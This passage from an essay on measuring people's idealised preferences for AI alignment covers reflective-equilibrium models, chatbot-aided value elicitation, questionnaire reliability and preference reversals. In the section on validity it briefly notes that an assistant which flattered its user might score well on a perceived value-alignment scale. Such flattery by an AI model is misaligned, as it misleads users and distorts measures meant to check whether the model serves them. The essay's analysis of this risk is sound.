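Both equilibria are also narrow, because nobody has shown Ruth what seriously ill people say about wanting to know, or given her the argument that patients could never trust good news if doctors told such lies. She might change her mind again if someone did.

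### A model that a computer can run

Descriptions of the method tend to be vague about what counts as a good fit and how much people should be willing to give up for it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced the vague parts with numbers. Their computer model starts with a fixed list of sentences on one topic and the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept, and their *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score,

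$$Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F,$$

where the weights are the ones Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples. All three parts have a maximum of 1.

*Account*, $A$, measures how well the theory and the commitments agree. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds a penalty of 1, and each implication of the theory that the person hasn't yet accepted adds 0.3. If the penalties total $a$ and the list has $N$ sentences (counting a sentence and its denial as one), then $A = 1-(a/N)^2$.

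*Systematicity*, $S$, is higher for theories with few principles that imply many sentences. If $k$ principles imply $m$ sentences, counting the principles themselves, then $S = 1-((k-1)/m)^2$. Any theory with a single principle therefore scores 1, even if it implies almost nothing.

*Faithfulness*, $F$, is $1-(f/N)^2$, where $f$ is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

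The computer holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the best commitments, and alternates until neither changes. This process must end, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls. A person's reflection isn't guaranteed to end. The LessWrong comment *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests that someone's conclusions might keep changing as they revisit old arguments.

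In this model, Fred and Ruth's list has six sentences, one for each of the four cases and one for each of the two principles. Once Fred has accepted everything his final principle implies, $A$ and $S$ are both 1. He has reversed one of his first answers, so $F = 1-(1/6)^2 \approx 0.972$ and his total is 0.997. Ruth has also reversed one answer, so she gets the same total. No other combination scores higher, and the computer would choose between the two principles at random. Confidence ratings could break the tie, but Beisbart and colleagues left them out to keep the model simple.

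If Ruth had kept both her principle and her original answer about the doctor, she would have scored only 0.990, because account has a larger weight than faithfulness. If those two weights were swapped, keeping the conflict would have scored 0.997 and removing it 0.990. How much the method makes people change their minds therefore depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same place

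Beisbart and colleagues first tried four sets of initial commitments on a list of seven sentences. Three led to the same end point, including one that contained a contradiction. The fourth was evenly balanced between two theories and could end with either, like Fred and Ruth.

They then ran simulations from 500 random starting points, and 95% reached a state with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% did. The highest possible score depends on a person's own initial commitments, so two people can both reach it and still disagree. They later simulated pairs of random starting points. Among the pairs in which each side reached a single full equilibrium, about a quarter reached the same one. On average, the end points were only a little more alike than the starting points.

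In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) could draw no general conclusion about how well the model performs, because the results depend too much on the weights and the number of sentences.

The model also gives the computer every case at once, whereas people usually meet cases one at a time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who worked separately through cases one at a time. When an intuition about a case clashed with a simulated person's rule, they could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or change how closely a case had to match it. Groups that began with different rules ended with nearly ten different equilibria. Even groups that began with the same rule tended to diverge, and they diverged more when people had intuitions about more of the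 cases, because each clash was another chance to respond differently.

The groups did well only when their members shared a great deal, including the starting rule, the order of the cases and the habits for dealing with clashes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider so much overlap very unlikely in practice. A questionnaire can let people revise earlier answers, whereas the simulated people could never reopen a settled case. That restriction made an equilibrium easier to reach but may also have preserved early differences.

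These simulations compare different people, but one person could also take any of these routes. Rawls accepted that someone's equilibrium might depend on the course of their reflection, and Carlsmith has a similar worry about divergent idealisations. A careful questioner would therefore treat Fred's end point as one of several he might have reached, and take him through the cases again by another route to see how many there are.

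### Reflecting with a chatbot

Few people can state a principle on request, and working out its implications is tedious. Two projects have used language models to help.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system in which a person looks at a few contrasting examples of behaviour and explains what they think of each. A language model guesses which features matter to them and suggests others they could consider. The person replies, and can revise their earlier explanations if their thinking has changed. The system then asks about the example for which the person's judgement is hardest to predict. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new examples.

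The researchers tested this with 21 people, who judged whether a character gathering apples on a small grid was respectful towards three others. Predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In another test, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the figures were 65% and 53%. That gain is very uncertain with so few people, and the researchers' interval for it runs from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgements did worse than the dialogue on respect, at 59%, but better on the car, at 79%.

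The dialogue helped the model predict people's judgements, but it may have done so by getting people to express their views more fully, without changing them. Only seven of the 21 people in the first test and one of the nine in the second revised their explanations. Everybody made the test judgements after the conversation, so there were no earlier answers to compare them with.

In interviews, some people said their idea of respect had broadened. Several had begun with simple rules about staying in one's own part of the orchard, then reconsidered after the chatbot suggested other features. They may have noticed something they already cared about, or they may have picked up the chatbot's idea. Researchers could check which by giving different people different suggestions. If people's definitions followed the suggestions they were given, the chatbot would be supplying the values it was meant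 to find.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people more directly which values they would move towards. They asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each person about what they pay attention to when they make such choices, and wrote the result on a *values card*. Instead of just "honesty", a card could list doubts about one's own claim and chances for the other person to share what they know. The person could edit the card until it seemed right.

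GPT-4 then wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become *wiser*. Klingefjord and colleagues call value B wiser than value A in some context if a person who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there, because B makes clear what really mattered about A or balances it with something else important. When most participants agreed that B was wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from A to B. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop, in which following the arrows led back to the start.

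About 97% of people reached a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder". Of all participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. The process typically took 15 minutes.

The cards seem mainly to help people express themselves. Feeling represented by a card is good evidence that the person recognises their values in it, but weaker evidence that they choose by it. Judgements about wisdom are closer to idealisation, because they concern how someone's values ought to change. But participants judged a fictional character, after reading a story that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. A useful check would be to give other participants an equally persuasive story about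 the opposite change.

The graph also combines the votes of many people, so an arrow in it may not hold for Fred. To adapt the method to one person, an interviewer could collect several cards from Fred, ask which he would be glad to outgrow, and return a month later to see whether he still agreed with his answers.

### What reflection leaves in place

Reflection should at least remove influences that people themselves consider irrelevant, such as question order. Professional philosophers should be unusually good at this, since they have spent years comparing cases and principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

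Every participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, each of which would kill one person. In one, somebody flips a switch that diverts the boxcar towards a single person. In the other, somebody pushes a man in front of it or drops him there through a trapdoor. Half the participants saw the switch first. Everyone also answered two questions about rescue programmes, one for a disease and one for a nuclear accident. In the disease question, they chose between a programme certain to save 200 of 800 people and one with a 25% chance of saving all 800. Each participant saw the results of one question described by how many people would be saved, and the results of the other by how many would die.

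Half the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about how they would respond if the case were different or worded differently. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

Order and wording affected the philosophers substantially, and at least as much as they affected the others. The instructions and the delay didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew these problems, called themselves experts on them, or said they had held a stable opinion before the study.

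Fifteen seconds is not much time to reflect, so we can learn little from the delay about a procedure that lasts several weeks. The result for people with stable opinions is more worrying, because many of them had presumably thought about these cases for years. But nobody in the study saw how the other order would have changed their answers, which a questionnaire could show them.

An earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman is a more direct problem for reflective equilibrium. People who saw the pushing case before the switch were more likely to rate the two alike. Philosophers who saw them in that order were also less likely to later accept the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The effect didn't appear for every principle, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman call this evidence tentative. But where it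 happens, a person's principle and judgements can fit together well because the order of the questions shaped both, so a good fit doesn't show that the order has stopped mattering.

A precaution is to vary the order of the cases between rounds and ask for principles again each time. If Fred's principle changes whenever the doctor's case comes before the friend's, he should see that before he settles on a principle.

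Other influences are harder to classify. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that extraversion still influenced judgements about free will among people who had passed a test of expertise on the subject. That is a bias for a philosopher seeking the truth about free will, but if we are trying to find out what Fred would want, his extraversion may simply be part of who he is.

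### Tidying up prejudice

An old objection to reflective equilibrium is that it makes people's prejudices consistent without justifying them. Richard Brandt argued that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so a set of such beliefs could fit together and still be fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who believes, calmly and with full confidence, that we are morally required to kill at random now and then. They argue that this belief could meet all of Rawls's conditions and survive into an equilibrium.

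Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that such a view almost certainly wouldn't survive, because it would have to fit with everything else the person believes, including what they think about the value of life and the reasons for having rules at all. They add that the mere possibility of a strange result doesn't discredit the method. Defenders also point out that wide equilibrium includes theories about where prejudices come from. Someone who learns that a strong reaction is probably left over from our evolutionary past can give it less weight.

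Critics such as Peter Singer think this makes the method almost empty, since any criticism of it becomes one more thing to consider while using it. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the description but denies that it is a serious fault. The method still rules out declaring some class of judgements correct in advance, or leaving one out. In a questionnaire, however, somebody has to choose which facts and arguments Fred sees. That selection limits how wide the equilibrium can be, so the record should include it.

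Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tested this charge with 11,250 set-ups of the formal model. It compared reflective equilibrium with a procedure that only trims the initial commitments until they follow from a few of them, and with one that drops a commitment at random when there is a contradiction. Reflective equilibrium did better than the trimming procedure with certain weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity over faithfulness, but the charge held under other weights.

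The complaint only partly applies to a questionnaire about idealised preferences, because the aim is to find out what Fred would want, which may be wrong. How much of his prejudice should remain depends on the conditions that define his idealised preferences. Suppose Fred would refuse to rent his flat to immigrants because he believes they don't pay. A narrow procedure could turn this into a principle about risk. If the conditions include full information, however, the questioner must show him the actual payment records. If he still refuses after seeing them and hearing the arguments, his answer is evidence of what he wants. Whether anyone should help him get it is a separate question.

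## Measuring how repeatable the answers are

Fred fills in a questionnaire about how much he values free time and scores 64. A day later, he might have scored 60 or 69 because he slept badly or read one question differently. Before anyone relies on the 64, they need to know how much it could have varied for reasons unrelated to what Fred wants.

### The error in a single score

The standard theory treats a person's observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error $E$:

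$$X = T + E.$$

The true score is the average score a person would get if they answered the questionnaire many times under the same conditions, with no memory of earlier attempts. It can still be wrong about what the person wants, because it includes any bias that shifts their answers in the same way every time.

If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of observed scores is the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors. Reliability, $r$, is the part due to true scores divided by the total. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical size of the error in one score:

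$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1-r},$$

where SD is the standard deviation, the typical distance between people's scores and the average.

Suppose scores for free time average 50, with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.80. The SEM is then 4.5 points. A 95% band extends 1.96 SEMs in each direction, or about 8.8 points (0.88 SD), so Fred's score of 64 becomes a range from 55 to 73. He very probably values free time more than the average person, but he might be anywhere from the top third to the top 1%.

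Comparing two of Fred's scores is harder because both contain error. The typical error in the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times the SEM, so the scores must differ by 12.4 points, or 1.24 SD, before chance is an unlikely explanation. If he scores 64 in March and 54 in June, the difference is only 10 points, so he may not have changed.

Longer questionnaires do better because errors on different items partly cancel, while the true scores add up. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a questionnaire with $k$ times as many comparable items:

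$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Raising the reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 requires a questionnaire $k = 4.75$ times as long, so a 20-item questionnaire would need 95 items. The longer questionnaire would halve the uncertainty band around a score, from ±0.88 SD to ±0.44 SD.

| Reliability | 95% band around one score | Difference needed between two scores | Times as many items to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
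| 0.25 | ±1.70 SD | 2.40 SD | 57 |
| 0.60 | ±1.24 SD | 1.75 SD | 12.7 |
| 0.70 | ±1.07 SD | 1.52 SD | 8.1 |
| 0.80 | ±0.88 SD | 1.24 SD | 4.75 |
| 0.90 | ±0.62 SD | 0.88 SD | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | ±0.44 SD | 0.62 SD | 1 |

The extra items are comparable only if they measure the same thing equally well and their errors are independent of those in the earlier items. By the ninetieth question about free time, most writers would be paraphrasing the first few.

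### Agreement within a sitting and between sittings

Researchers usually estimate reliability in one of two ways. *Internal consistency*, most often reported as Cronbach's alpha, is how closely the items agree with one another in a single sitting. *Retest stability* is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. If Fred has argued with his manager that day, his answers about free time might agree closely with one another but add up to a different score from last week's.

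Alpha can also be high when each question is not very reliable on its own. In *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?*, people rated 12 dilemmas on how acceptable it would be to harm one person to help others, and the alpha was 0.92. Working back from that figure with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of only about 0.49 for a single dilemma.

Value questionnaires often have few items per value. The revised version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire measures 19 values with three portraits each, and *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports alphas from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature. At 0.59, the band around one person's score is about ±1.25 SD. Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority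 of groups. That level of reliability is useful for comparing countries but much less useful for describing one person.

When people retake questionnaires on values and moral attitudes, the correlations between their first and second scores are mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. *Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* used 17 items to measure four broad groups of values and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 after a year. The equivalent correlations in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* were 0.71 to 0.78. *Moral expansiveness short form* found a correlation of 0.61 after five weeks for a short scale of how widely people extend moral concern.

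*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) collects several earlier results. The best known are for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its retest correlations were 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another, so the reliability of even a well-known questionnaire is uncertain.

A retest correlation below 1 could reflect error or real change, and comparing different intervals helps tell them apart. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* measured the same people's values in seven waves over 12 years. Successive waves, one to three years apart, correlated at about 0.53 on average. The correlation over the full 12 years was 0.44, but it would have been about 0.02 if all the shortfall from 1 between successive waves had been real change that built up from wave to wave.

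The interval between successive waves also made little difference, with correlations averaging 0.54 over one year and 0.53 over three. Extending this slow decline back to an interval of zero gives about 0.55, a rough estimate of the reliability. Dividing the observed 12-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.55 gives a correlation of 0.80 between people's underlying values 12 years apart. On this estimate, most of the apparent instability is error, and the values change slowly. However, any mistake a person makes in every wave counts as part of the underlying value.

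A smaller comparison in *Moralized Rationality* supports the same conclusion. It measured how far people treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter. People's first scores correlated with their own later scores at 0.75 after two months in one group, and at 0.79 after four months in another.

Error also appears when people repeat the task within minutes. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had about 100 people rank ten values twice in one sitting. Another 100 ordered the values twice by picking the most and least important from small sets. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. It averaged 0.47 for rankings and 0.69 for best-worst choices. A tau of 0.47 means that about 12 of the 45 possible pairs of values were in a different order the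 second time.

Best-worst choices took almost twice as long as ranking and showed each value six times, so some of their advantage may come from collecting more answers about each value. A fairer test would compare best-worst choices with the average of two rankings.

Wording affected repeatability at least as much as method did. Some people saw a value as "benevolence" the first time and as "helpful, honest, forgiving" the second, or the reverse. With the same wording both times, tau was 0.55 for rankings and 0.82 for best-worst choices, but with different wording it fell to 0.31 and 0.41. Researchers who repeat a question in the same words will therefore underestimate the error due to wording.

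The middle of the list was the least stable. The value in sixth place changed 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the one in first place. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, also found that more important values tended to be more stable over two years among 2,875 Australian adults. Fred's questioners can be more confident about what he puts first than about the order of the values he cares about only moderately.

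### The same kidney patients, twenty times

Correlations describe groups, but a person who will have an AI act on their answers may care more about how often they would give the same answer again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

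Six of the 60 pairs came up in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers intended three of them to be easy and three to divide people. They swapped which side each patient appeared on and changed the order of the details to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

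In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Of all the answers, 53% favoured the first patient.

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people departed from their usual choice for a pair. In the second study, they did so in 12% to 14% of answers on the three divisive pairs and in 1% or less on the easy ones. In the first study, only one pair was really divisive, and people departed from their usual choice there 10% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, somewhat wider than these figures for individual pairs.) Some people split their answers evenly on a divisive pair and others always gave the same answer, but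 only five of the 52 were fully consistent on all six pairs.

If each answer matches a person's usual choice 86% of the time, the chance that two answers match each other is

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76.$$

This is close to the 74% that Abdel Haq and colleagues found when people saw the same pair of life stories again. The calculation assumes that everyone answers equally consistently. Allowing for differences between people raises the average agreement to nearly 80%.

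The 86% also slightly overstates people's consistency, because the researchers identified each person's usual choice from the same answers. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 presentations would appear to follow a usual choice about 59% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the divisive pairs in the second study, people averaged 11 to 14 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9 to 10 seconds on the others. A confirmation window let them go back, but they did so less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes were slips they noticed at once. The amount of detail wasn't a good explanation either, since one of the easy pairs differed in as many respects as the divisive ones.

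The closeness of the choice explained more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. The further apart the two patients' scores were, the more stable the person's choice between them, with a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive pairs. The logistic choice model predicts this pattern. The pattern is awkward for adaptive questionnaires because they select close choices, which people are least likely to answer the same way when asked again.

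Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and used it to predict every possible choice, 5.76 million of them in the second study. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of these. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error. Two models of the same simulated person agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 choices aren't enough to determine a rule exactly.

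The researchers interpret the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But someone with a fixed rule who applied it carelessly would also fall below 89%. A better baseline would be a simulated person with a fixed rule who makes as many random errors as the real participants.

Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. The comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more fitting error.

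In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight details per patient. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, a third of those who passed the attention checks. People departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and again did so more often on difficult pairs. Models of the same person agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

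Instability makes a person's choices harder to predict. For people who were unsteady in both their repeated answers and their session models, a network trained on their own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for people who were steady in both.

### Dilemmas, ratings and gambles

The answers in the kidney studies may have been unusually unstable because the cases were so artificial. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested six well-known dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. They had 288 people rate each dilemma twice, about a week apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

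Almost half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from approving of the killing to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points. The retest correlation for a single dilemma averaged 0.66, within the usual range for moral questionnaires.

The dilemmas also show why studies should report correlation and agreement separately. In a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, 8% of ratings crossed the midpoint and the correlation was 0.61. In one about killing a baby, more ratings crossed the midpoint (12%), yet the correlation was higher (0.74). Most people probably rejected killing the patient, so the real differences between people were small, which lowers the correlation.

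For attitudes to risk, the type of question makes a large difference to reliability. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. Self-ratings, such as how willing people say they are to take risks, had an estimated reliability of 0.61. Reports of how often people did risky things averaged 0.60, but ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. Choice tasks, such as picking between lotteries, had a reliability of 0.25.

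At 0.25, two scores from the same person could differ by 2.4 SD through chance alone, which makes a single score almost useless for describing an individual. Most choice tasks already combine several choices, while most self-ratings are a single question, so a lack of items doesn't fully explain the gap. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people rating themselves can draw on memories of many occasions, whereas a choice task shows how they handled one structured situation, where skill with numbers may also affect the result.

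Combining many measures makes a score more repeatable. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* uses a general risk score derived from 39 measures of all three types. The score's retest reliability over six months was 0.85 among 106 people, higher than that of any of the choice tasks.

None of this makes self-ratings more accurate. Someone who thinks of himself as cautious may say so every year while driving much too fast. If Fred's questioners want to know how he trades pay against risk, they still need to give him choices, and many more of them than one short list of lotteries contains.

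### Four reasons for a changed answer

Suppose Fred picks the first kidney patient on Monday and the second on Thursday. We can't tell from these two answers alone whether he made a slip, had no preference between the patients, changed his mind, or learned something about what he thinks from the questions themselves.

| Why the answer changed | Pattern to expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | He soon returns to his usual answer, and sometimes strays even when one option is much better | Repeat some questions within a session, with the sides and order changed |
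| Indifference | He switches mostly between options he likes about equally | Let him answer "about equal", then improve one option slightly and see whether he now picks it every time |
| A real change of mind | The new answer lasts, and he can say what led to it | Ask at least three times, and ask what happened in between |
| Learning from the questionnaire | His answers shift or settle as he gets practice | Compare people who have answered before with randomly chosen newcomers |

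Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used three rounds to look for real changes of mind. People who had changed a rating between the first and second rounds were more likely to change again in the third, whereas most changes made for good reasons should have lasted. About 16% of people said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. So reasons seem to explain a minority of the changes, although people don't always remember why they changed their minds.

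Answers were also somewhat steadier in later rounds, with the average correlation rising from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two. People may have been working out what they thought, or remembering their earlier ratings. The people with the least steady answers may also have dropped out, since only 241 of the 288 participants remained in the analysis.

Keswani and colleagues had the same difficulty with their steadiest participants, who relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. These participants may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a model should give more weight to their early answers. Or they may have learned which details they cared about, in which case it should give more weight to their late ones. The choices alone fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues recommend that future studies also collect people's reasons.

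Fred's questioners can't cleanly test for learning when he is their only subject, because they can't compare him with an otherwise identical person who skipped the earlier questions. They could, however, save some similar questions until the end. If his answers are steady on the old questions but erratic on the new ones, he has probably been remembering his answers.

### Averaging and its limits

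If each answer has a constant bias $b$, which averaging can't remove, and an independent random error of typical size $s$, which it reduces, the typical error of an average of $n$ answers is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a mistaken belief about his pension makes Fred's lowest acceptable pay 3 percentage points too high, and his answers also vary randomly by about 4 points. The typical error of one answer is then 5 points. Averaging 16 answers reduces it to 3.2 points, but averaging more answers would never bring it below 3. Showing Fred the correct pension figure could at once remove the 3-point error caused by his mistaken belief.

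Averaging can do harm when a preference has changed for a good reason. Fred first said he would need at least 90% of his pay to accept a four-day week, and his reconsidered answers were 79% and 78%. The average of all three is 82%, so if Fred relied on it he would refuse his employer's offer of 80%. Answers from before and after such a change should not be averaged together.

The closeness of the last two answers isn't strong evidence that he has settled, either. If his answers varied randomly by 4 points, more than a quarter of all pairs would fall within the two-point limit in his stopping rule. The rule also allows several attempts, which makes it more likely that two answers will be close by chance.

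A published reliability can't supply the missing figure, because the standard error of measurement treats everyone as equally error-prone and the kidney studies found that they aren't. Fred's questioners have to estimate his own error from his own repeated answers. They could ask him ten different questions about pay and hours, repeat them a fortnight later in new wording, and calculate

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum d^2}{2n}},$$

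where each $d$ is the difference between his two answers to a question, in percentage points of pay, and $n$ is the number of questions. With ten questions, the estimate would typically be off by about a fifth. If it came out at 4 points, the average of his last two answers, 78.5%, would have a 95% band from roughly 73% to 84%, and the offer of 80% would be too close to call.

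## Checking whether the answers reflect what the person would want

Fred's reconsidered answers suggest that he would take a four-day week at about 78% of his pay. The right figure is whatever he would say if he were rested, consistent and fully informed, but nobody can ask that version of him. His questioners therefore have no known value to check the 78% against, whereas you can check a kitchen thermometer by seeing whether it reads zero in melting ice.

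Psychologists call an independent standard of this kind a *criterion*, and when they don't have one, they argue for validity from indirect evidence. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* for a 13-item questionnaire about whether an AI system seems to understand its user's values and act on them. They report *convergent* validity (scores agree with measures of related things), *discriminant* validity (scores don't just duplicate measures of something else, such as trust) and *known-groups* validity (scores differ between cases that ought to differ). This evidence supports reading the scores as users' perceptions, which is all that Hegemann and colleagues claim. An assistant that flattered its user might also score well. A questionnaire about idealised preferences has to support a stronger claim, about what somebody would want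 in conditions they have never been in.

### Four substitutes for the criterion

| Check | What a pass shows | How a bad questionnaire could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods give the same answer | The answer doesn't depend on one format | The same mistake affects every method, such as Fred's wrong belief about his pension |
| The answer survives new information and arguments | It didn't rest on the errors that the information corrected | The person is stubborn, or the questioner picked one-sided facts |
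| The person later endorses the result without regret | They can live with it | People get used to what they have, and never see how the alternative would have gone |
| The answer predicts choices the person makes in better conditions | It tracks something that guides them when they are informed, rested and experienced | The better conditions leave the relevant fault in place |

The last check is the most useful one for the four-day week, because Fred can try both arrangements for three months and then choose again. But his choice after the trial is still only a substitute for his idealised preference. If he hates admitting mistakes, he may stick with his earlier answer regardless of what the Fridays were like.

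If two checks share a weakness, passing both is little more evidence than passing one. Failures are also ambiguous, because when two methods disagree, one may still be right.

### Prices and choices

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, \$3.95 and \$3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between the bets in pairs like this. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

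If both tasks measured the same preference, students should usually have put the higher price on the bet they chose. But they chose the safer bet 51% of the time and gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. After choosing the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one in 83% of cases, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. Carelessness could explain this only if students had only a weak preference between the bets, but they rated their preference just as strong when they went on to reverse it as when they didn't.

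Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only their choices. Participants named the most they would pay for a bet, which kept prices lower, and the reversal rate after choosing the safer bet fell to 51%. The rate was 56% in a third experiment, in which 14 men played for real money and could revise their answers after being reminded of them.

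A retest wouldn't reveal that a person's choices contradict their prices if both are repeatable. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times, even though he had priced the riskier one higher each time (500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safer one). When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

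Fred's questionnaire asks for the lowest share of his pay he would accept, which may lead him to think mainly about money. His questioners should also have him choose between fully described jobs. Suppose his choices imply that he would accept anything above 72%, but his stated minimum is 78%. One of the methods may be distorting a preference he already has, or he may have no preference that precise and be constructing one each time he is asked. Either way, they should report a range that covers both figures, which will be wider than the range from repeating either method alone.

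Wording can change people's answers even when the task stays the same, as it did when philosophers answered a question about a disease. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman posed the original version in 1981, asking people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. Among people who read how many lives each programme would save, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-third chance of saving all 600. In a separate group that read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently had they read the other version.

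Some respondents may have taken "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the versions weren't equivalent. This is another reason to ask people what they understood. If Fred's answers stay the same when his questioners reword the questions, the wording isn't producing them, though something else still could be.

### Answers for an audience

People also adjust their answers to look good. In a 1998 paper, the sociologists Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson compared ways of asking Americans about religious attendance. When people filled in a form themselves instead of answering an interviewer, about a third fewer claimed to attend every week. Asking people how they had spent their time, without singling out religion, had a similar effect.

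The extra claims are errors in a survey of what people do, but they are harder to interpret in a questionnaire about what people *would want*. Someone who falsely says he goes to church every week may be trying to impress the interviewer, or he may be describing the life he wishes he led, which is close to what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Asking him in private helps distinguish the two, because he should still report a sincere aspiration when there is nobody to impress.

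The same difficulty arises when people's choices don't match what they said they would do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a live version of the trolley problem. Some participants faced two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They believed the five were about to get a very painful electric shock unless they pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) Other participants only read a description of the situation. Of those who faced the real cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who read the description said they would. Participants' answers to the usual written dilemmas also did not predict what they did with the mice.

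Economists often trust the action over the stated answer in such cases. That is sensible for predicting behaviour, but less so for identifying idealised preferences, because a person who smokes every day may still be right that they want to quit. The people with the mice had real stakes but only seconds to decide. Those with the written version were calmer, but nothing depended on their answers. Neither group was in ideal conditions, so we can infer from the gap that at least one set of answers is inaccurate, but not which. The table therefore specifies choices made in *better* conditions rather than just any actual choices.

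### Reasons for answers that nobody gave

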